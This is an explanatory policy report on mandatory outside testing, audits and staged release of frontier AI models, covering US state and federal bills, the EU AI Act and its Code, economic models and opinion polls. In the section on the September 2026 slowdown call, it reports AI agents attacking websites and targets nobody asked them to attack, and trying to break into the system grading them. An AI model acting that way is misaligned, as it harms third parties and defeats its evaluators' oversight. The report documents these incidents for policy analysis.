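# Mandatory Third-Party Testing and Staged Release of Frontier AI Models

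## What a testing requirement before release would change

Mandatory third-party testing would require developers of the most capable AI models to let outsiders test a model before the public can use it. Supporters often pair it with staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and checks the model before each step. Some versions would also forbid release until an official body agrees that the model meets set benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly concern safety, though a few proposals add ethical, social and environmental ones.

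As of early December 2026, no law in the United States requires a developer to get anyone else's agreement before releasing a model. In spring 2026, the American developer Anthropic chose to hold back a model called Mythos because of what it could do in cyberattacks. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) took the episode as a reminder that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives, and that another chief executive might choose differently. A testing requirement would move some of that decision out of the company. How much would depend on what happens after the test, and the proposals differ on this far more than their names suggest.

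### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so models drop out of the class as better ones appear. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* have abilities severe enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition says "could" because a rule that requires testing has to identify the models it covers before anyone has tested them. The paper concedes that this wording is too loose for a statute. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold instead, usually 10^26 arithmetic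 operations in training.

A developer first trains a model to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, which produces a large set of numbers called the model's weights. The developer then adjusts the model, partly by having people rate its answers, and tests it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent more than six months adjusting and testing GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the company also brought in outside specialists during that time to look for failures.

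Staff may use a model for their own work well before it goes on sale, which complicates lawmaking. Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers try models on small groups and use them in-house before any wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. They also note that someone can steal a model before any customer has used it.

A developer can release a model inside a product such as a chatbot, or through a programming interface to which other firms' software sends requests. Either way the model stays on machines the developer controls, and the developer can restrict it or switch it off. A developer can also publish the model's weights, but nobody can recall them afterwards. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

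Altman said OpenAI releases models to gradually larger groups and makes corrections along the way because a company cannot foresee every use or failure. Staged release is therefore already company practice. The proposal would make the stages legally binding and let someone outside the company review the evidence between them.

### Who counts as a third party

The terms for different kinds of testers come from product standards. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, an explainer from NIST, the federal standards agency, defines the first party as a product's supplier, the second party as its buyer or user, and a third party as an independent body with no interest in the transaction between them. OpenAI does first-party testing when it tests its own model, and a bank does second-party testing when it tries out a model before buying it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, is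 a third party. NIST treats government separately because of its special role in regulation, but a government laboratory is also neither the developer nor, usually, the customer. Most proposals for outside testing allow for both government laboratories and independent bodies like METR.

The developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from passing it. Brundage and colleagues argue that when developers test their own models, teams that work closely together stop voicing doubts, and commercial deadlines push safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outside testers are freer to report problems, but they often see too little of the model and the company to find them.

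Testing a model is also different from auditing a company. A test measures something about the model, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software. An auditor checks whether the company's claims are true and whether it meets a standard. This can involve reading records and interviewing staff, and the auditor could finish without testing the model. News reports describe several laws and bills as testing rules when they are audit rules.

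### Four levels of obligation

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and wants to start selling it on 1 April. The law could intervene at any of four levels, each with a different outcome for the model.

The lightest requirement is **disclosure**. The developer must typically publish its plan for handling catastrophic risks and its own account of what its testing found, but it can release the model without outside testing. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, works this way.

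Under a **periodic audit**, an outsider checks the developer on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on when models are released. According to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028 for developers that train models above 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework and sends the full report to the state. In the example, the model goes on sale on 1 April and the auditor may arrive in October. If the company broke its framework in March, the state would learn of it after the model had been in use for half a year.

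**Review without veto** lets outsiders test a model before release but leaves the release decision to the developer. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days beforehand. If government testers found something alarming two days before the planned release, the developer could still go ahead. The order is voluntary, but a statute could make the access compulsory and still leave the final decision to the developer.

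**Release approval** takes the decision to release a model away from the developer. The clearest current example is the American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give a covered model to the National Security Agency, which would have 30 days to examine it and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. A model finished on 1 March might therefore wait until 30 April. However, the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

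Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes for AI safety, neither of which could block a model, found problems that developers fixed before release. This is some evidence against Hatheway's view that looking at a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. But those developers had invited the testers in and were willing to listen. We can learn little from these cases about a developer that disagrees with a finding or has a rival's launch to beat, and those are the situations for which people want a veto.

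The phrase "mandatory testing" covers nearly all of this range, and many proposals that carry the label stop short of release approval. For example, Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, as a bill to write testing requirements into federal law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists the bill's contents as published information, plans for managing severe risks, incident reports and review by independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators with some form of government recognition. None of these makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. The discussion draft behind the bill was similar. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists audits every six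 months, disclosure before each release and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to submit their models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers could deploy their models only if they complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Compliance chiefly means taking part in the programme and handing over code, weights and training data on request, which is a much weaker requirement than passing the tests.

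Opinion polls are vague in the same way. Jefferson Public Radio reports that roughly three in four Californians said in a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey that government should require testing of advanced models. A respondent who wanted a published test result and one who wanted a federal veto could both have answered yes.

### From licensing to transparency

The American debate began near the top of this scale and has mostly moved down it. In July 2023, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft set out ways to make developers meet safety standards, from least to most strict: industry could certify itself, a supervisory authority could inspect and fine developers, or government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one.

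For the deployment licence they pointed to medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. For the development licence they pointed to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before flying, and to the federal programme that requires laboratories holding dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections. They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and only where other methods looked inadequate, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. They also worried that early rules would become fixed before anyone understood the technology, that a regulator short of expertise would fall under the industry's influence, and that compliance costs would favour the leading companies.

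The idea had reached the Senate two months earlier, at a hearing on 16 May 2023, where Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). Altman asked for an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, a set of tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. Gary Marcus, a professor and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, and an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, "the point at which technology meets society", and saw no need for a new agency, though when pressed she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Altman made a weaker request in his written statement, asking the government to consider "licensing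 or registration". A company that only has to register a model does not have to wait for approval.

Hawley and Blumenthal took up the stronger version in September 2023, when their framework proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed licensing as the first of the framework's five pillars. No licensing law followed, and by 2025 the two senators were proposing the testing programme described above.

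California came closer to a statute with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, or using it in-house for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have forbidden release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable, and would have required a yearly outside audit from 2026.

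Even so, SB 1047 would not have required a licence or approval. The developer would have judged the risk itself and sent the attorney general a signed statement up to 30 days after first release. The state would have enforced the law by suing. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, such as updates to the compute threshold, but not individual models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on cost and computation could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. Both objections concern which models the bill covered. He did not object to outside audits, and he agreed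 with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

A year later, California enacted SB 53, which kept the published safety plans and incident reports but dropped the yearly audit and the ban on risky releases. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 on similar lines. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), the act requires a single independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under the law. The legislatures were adopting parts of the third thing Altman had asked for in 2023, the audits, but not the licence.

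### Where agreement ends in December 2026

Outside assessment now has wide, though not universal, support. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and more than 200 researchers and evaluators backed a letter on standards for the work. It also reports that the heads of leading AI companies committed to third-party auditors after a run of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test attacked real websites. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates support disclosure and third-party auditing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that members of both parties support bills that would make a risk framework compulsory for frontier developers. During the Illinois debate, however,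 TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the audit rule would have private firms make highly subjective judgements, WTOP News reports.

Compulsory approval before release has no such coalition. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat who introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler, argues that voluntary testing cannot replace a national security review. MeriTalk quotes him describing whether safeguards should be mandatory or voluntary as a central disagreement in AI policy. The president's June order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both figures fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a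 veto, so an approval rule would need either the president's signature or many Republican votes.

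## Reasons for and against slowing releases by law

Developers already test their models, and Anthropic held Mythos back though no law required it. Supporters of a legal requirement therefore have to explain why companies would otherwise release too soon. The usual economic explanation is that a developer suffers only part of the harm from its mistakes. If criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss, while the developer keeps its subscription revenue. So when the developer decides whether to test for another month, it considers all the sales it would lose but only a fraction of the hospital's loss.

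One objection is that courts can already make companies pay for the harm their products cause. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told AI executives in September 2026 that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The economist Joshua Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, modelled a choice between two competing technologies and found that liability after the fact beats restrictions beforehand in many cases. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so a developer worth $50 billion has the same amount at stake whether its model does $60 billion of damage or $600 billion. Victims also have to show which model did the damage. Lawsuits therefore look adequate for ordinary harms but much weaker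 as a protection against the catastrophes that testing bills address.

Developers also know things about their models that outsiders can't see. Sacks wrote "I don't see what you see in the lab" and concluded that the executives should decide for themselves whether to slow down. The same gap is an equally good argument for outside testing, because insurers, customers and legislators can't judge a risk that only the developer has measured. Officials would still need enough expertise to understand the results. The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'* reports that Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, complained that too few members of Congress keep up with the technology. Evaluators who can do this work are also scarce.

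AI executives put the most weight on competition. A developer that delays a model while its rivals release theirs loses customers and investors, so each company may hurry even if all of them would prefer to go slower.

### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made that argument publicly on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two developments had changed his mind about speed. Since roughly the summer, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the system grading them. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions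 of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed slowing progress without halting it, in three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to make the other companies do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. He said some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wanted laws for what one company can't do alone. The compulsory part of his first step is inspection, which falls well short of requiring approval for releases.

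Amodei also explained how extra time could be used, which had been an open question about the 2023 proposal for a pause. He thought a pause made little sense then because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. They can learn a great deal from today's models, he wrote, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on the work people do during it, and a law that made a finished model sit untouched for 60 days would achieve very little.

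Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, endorsed the essay the same day. President Trump rejected it the next day, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he called the warnings a hoax, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*. But Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, called Amodei's steps "actually pretty sensible", though as a model for the private sector to follow. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the essay did not go far enough. He had already announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently.

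Trump's objection about China is stronger against a long pause than against a short test. If the American lead is six months, a review that delays every release by the same 30 days would shorten it by at most one month, and wouldn't shorten it at all if the developer would have spent that month on its own checks. Repeated long delays could use up the lead, and an American rule would largely not reach Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. Amodei replies that companies could coordinate without giving up the lead. That depends on how long the lead is and whether rivals keep the agreement, and the essay's third step, which covers China, is the hardest to carry out.

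Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Sacks called the essay an attempt at "regulatory capture". Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, that the regulation would drive the companies asking for it into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks's worry is more plausible, because a $50 million test is a small expense for a very large company but could bankrupt a start-up. Legislators can address this by exempting small companies, as Illinois does with its $500 million revenue threshold.

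Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but concludes that the industry should not regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a harmful race, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If the motives of AI executives are doubtful, that counts against leaving release decisions to them at least as much as it counts against the rules they ask for.

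### Lost benefits and premature rules

Delaying a release can also harm people. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a new model would speed up medical research, more people may die with each month of delay, and nobody will be able to identify them.

How much harm a delayed release does depends on what holds progress back. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. On this view, a month's wait for a model is short compared with the steps that follow, although it still delays each of them. They want people to ask how trials could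 become faster, and the same could be asked about tests of AI models.

Kapoor and colleagues write that a slower pace "can buy valuable time", but they object when protecting existing arrangements becomes the goal, as in the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also criticise people who treat slower capability growth as the main protection against AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever any one developer does, so their approach centres on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A test before release could be one defence among many in that approach, but it wouldn't be enough on its own.

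Timing is also a problem for the law. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock write that governments must choose between acting early, with poor information and badly designed rules, and acting too late. Amodei made a similar point about the industry's own lobbying in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he wrote that safety advocates had asked mostly for transparency laws and similar measures because nobody could yet tell what stronger rules should contain. Winter and Bullock recommend that governments build the capacity to regulate now, while much is still uncertain. A testing law could follow that advice by requiring developers to submit models and leaving the tests to an agency that can revise them. This reduces the risk of obsolete rules but gives the agency more discretion, which opponents of licensing dislike.

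### What two economic models imply

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study when caution is worthwhile. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, but nobody knows beforehand. After a disaster, some sectors that switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology has become by then.

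In this model, time without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming. Until a disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). For illustration, if μ starts at 10% and λ is 0.2 a year, μ falls to about 4% after five years without a disaster and about 1.5% after ten. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and to speed up as μ falls.

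As an invented example of the rule, suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 120 with the new one. A disaster would cause damage of 240 a year for as long as the sector stayed on the new technology, and there is an even chance that the sector would be unable to switch back. Output from the old technology grows by 1% a year, output and damage from the new one grow by 3%, and future values are discounted by 5% a year. A sector that can't switch back loses old output worth 100 ÷ (0.05 − 0.01) = 2,500 today and suffers net damage worth (240 − 120) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = 6,000. The expected loss from a disaster is half the total of 8,500, or 4,250, so a gain of 20 a year justifies adopting the new technology only if the yearly chance of disaster is below 20 ÷ 4,250, or about 0.47%.

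If the new technology grows by 4% a year, the damage also grows faster, the loss from getting stuck rises to 14,500, and the acceptable yearly chance of disaster falls to about 0.28%. The paper's most surprising result is that when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

In the economic model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax set separately for each sector can correct this completely. If the government can't tailor taxes by sector, it can still improve the outcome by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. A uniform rule for all sectors helps but generally doesn't reach the best outcome. This is a reason not to rely on a single check at release, which treats an AI model the same whether it is used in a poetry app or a power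 station.

The case for delay depends on the assumptions of Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, though. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. If people learn mostly by using an AI system, as Altman said of OpenAI's gradual releases, delaying its release also delays the learning. The economic model leaves out foreign rivals. It also measures welfare by output, so it gives little weight to the death of a patient waiting for a cure. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret the results with caution.

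The second model covers how a regulator should treat a single algorithm whose effects are uncertain, and its conclusion changed between revisions. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing alone produced the best outcome for society. Testing combined with liability for harm to others came close when tests were cheap, even if developers could not pay for all the harm they caused. Testing catches some dangers before release, and liability gives developers a reason to care about the dangers that tests miss.

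Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a different answer from their 2023 version. They allow the developer and the regulator to disagree about how risky an algorithm is. Taxes on harm then fail because the regulator can't see what the developer believes, and a developer who thinks the danger is tiny expects to owe almost no tax and goes ahead. They propose two stages instead. The regulator first decides whether the algorithm can go straight to the public or must go through a limited trial. After the trial, it decides between public release and withdrawal. This reaches the social optimum in their model. It is close to staged release with a veto, since the regulator needs the power to refuse release at the second stage. The result supports release approval more strongly than the 2023 version did, but it assumes the regulator can run an informative trial and read the outcome correctly.

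### When a test is worth the wait

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the length of the delay. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a major harm if its developer released it untested, and *H* the size of that harm. The test has a chance *s* of catching the danger in time. It delays the model by *d* months, each of which would have brought benefits worth *B*, and costs *c* to run. The test pays when

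s × p × H > B × d + c.

Suppose a model would bring $2 billion of benefits a month, and testing it would cost $50 million and delay its release by one month. The total cost of testing is then $2.05 billion. Suppose also that the test catches half of all dangers and that the harm would be $100 billion. The expected benefit of testing is $50 billion times *p*, the probability that the model would cause that harm if released untested, so the test is worth its cost if *p* is above 4.1%.

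The formula leaves out false alarms and rivals. For example, the test might wrongly flag one safe model in ten, and clearing it might take three more months. There might also be an even chance that a rival releases an equally dangerous, untested model during the month, so that the harm happens anyway.

| Case | The test pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| One-month delay | 4.1% |
| Two-month delay | 8.1% |
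| No delay, because the test runs while the developer prepares the launch | 0.1% |
| One-month delay, plus false alarms | 5.2% |
| One-month delay, rival releases half the time | 8.2% |
| The same, but the rival's model also supplies the missing benefits | 4.2% |

A rival's release matters less than the political debate suggests. It halves the harm that the test can prevent, but it also gives the public a substitute for the delayed model, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The developer still loses customers, and a government may care a great deal which country they go to, but these concerns about who wins the market have little bearing on whether the test is worthwhile for the public.

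The delay matters far more than the price of the test. At these values, a review that runs alongside the developer's own preparations is worthwhile even if only one model in a thousand is dangerous. The size of the harm matters just as much. If the worst outcome were a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, the threshold in California's SB 1047, a one-month delay would not be worthwhile even if the attack were certain. A compulsory delay makes sense only for models that might do very great damage.

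Amodei and Trump disagree mainly about *p*, which nobody can measure directly. The first tests would have some value that the formula leaves out, because their results would help people estimate *p* for later models.

### The two errors in drug approval

Gary Marcus and others have proposed regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs. Drug approval shows why such an agency struggles to get the delay right, since it can approve a drug that harms people or delay one that would have helped them. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey prevented a disaster by refusing to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. In countries where it was sold, thousands of children were born with severe deformities.

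Delaying a useful drug can also kill people, but the victims are rarely identified. In an invented example, an agency reviews ten drugs. Nine would each save 1,000 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 5,000 people before anyone withdrew it. A six-month review that catches the tenth drug prevents 5,000 deaths, while 4,500 people die because the other nine are delayed. At seven months, 5,250 people die from the delay and the review does more harm than good. Officials who face this trade-off are also biased toward delay, because the public blames them for deaths from a drug they approved and seldom hears about deaths from a drug they held back. An AI regulator with a veto would probably feel the same pressure to keep asking for one more test.

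The comparison with drug approval has limits. People who take a medicine get the benefit and bear most of the risk, whereas a cyberattack or biological weapon built with a model's help would hurt people who never used the model. That strengthens the case for regulating AI before release. On the other hand, drug trials measure a medicine's benefits as well as its harms. Frontier models are tested mainly for dangers, so a regulator would know much more about the harm it might prevent than about the benefits it was delaying.

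### What the public wants

Most Americans favour slower AI development. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, with 9% opposed. It also found that 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

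Support for slowing down is weaker when the question is less leading. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% called a slowdown a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants AI slowed but not stopped, and also wants the United States to develop it faster than China does. These polls came within weeks of Amodei's essay and the news about rogue agents, so some of the alarm may fade.

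The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of 1,601 Californian adults surveyed in June and July 2025 wanted government to require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and to publish or provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. Some 57% agreed strongly. But the question was about companies testing their own systems, and a law requiring that would be much milder than one requiring approval before release. Respondents were also less worried about the harms that such laws target than about privacy, which was among the greatest concerns of 72%, compared with 38% for AI's use in chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

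Democrats and Republicans differ modestly on AI safety and more on the speed of development. Majorities of both parties told AP-NORC pollsters in autumn 2026 that government should make sure AI stays under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

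## Laws that already require outside assessment

No American law yet requires developers to let outsiders test their models, although most Americans tell pollsters they want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. As of December 2026, two of the main laws on frontier models are in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the European rules call for outside testing before release, through a code that companies can decline to sign.

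### The European Union

The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European technology policy think tank interface, calls the Act's rules for general-purpose models the world's first binding requirements of their kind. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, but does not require outsiders to do the evaluation. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

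That requirement comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, as CSET points out, and under the Code's terms, following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Meta declined to sign in summer 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still meet Article 55, but they can propose their own way of doing so.

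Outside testing was arguably the most contentious part of the drafting, according to interface's *Position Statement*. The first draft would have required signatories to arrange independent expert testing before deployment, for example by the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI (The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*). The final version still requires independent evaluators but allows two exemptions.

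A signatory can skip outside evaluations if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The reference can be a model that has been through the Code's full risk process, or one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025.

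The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. Every signatory must cover at least four risks: large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a new model is better than its predecessor at hacking but only matches it at biology, the developer needs outside evaluators for cyberattacks but can rely on its own staff for biology. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could need no outside testing. The developer makes these judgements itself but must justify them to the AI Office.

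The other exemption covers a developer that looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer can go ahead without outside testing, as long as it accounts for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so this exemption may apply more often than its wording suggests.

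When a signatory does bring in evaluators, it must give them adequate access, information and time. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most tests. The developer decides whether to release the model by applying its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must send the AI Office a report that explains the decision and how the evaluators' findings affected it. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.

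The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that breaks the rules or ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million.

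### Disclosure in California and New York

California's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess such risks. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, though it could comply by disclosing that it used none.

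A developer that promises outside testing in its framework must carry it out, because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Breaking that promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The developer writes the framework and can change it, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

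The August 2025 version of SB 53 had a section on independent third-party audits, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but the text enacted a month later does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent" where catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

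*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The pace of change is a good argument against writing specific tests into a statute, but a weaker one against verification, because an auditor can check whether a company kept its own promises without the state prescribing any test.

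New York ended up with nearly the same law as California. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with legislators, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought the act into line with SB 53.

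The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one. New York goes further than California in a few ways. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules under it (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay towards the office's costs, and fines rise to $3 million after a first violation (BillTrack50).

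Advocates pushed for mandatory outside audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law requires them, according to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois copied most of its law from the other two and added the audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond both. Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can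 restrict note-taking.

The auditor must report any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the staff responsible for safety have real authority. The act does not require the auditor to test models. If a company's framework says that outsiders will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks whether they did, but if the framework describes only internal tests, the auditor checks those.

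Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials who request the report are still entitled only to a version redacted for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. The penalty for skipping the audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

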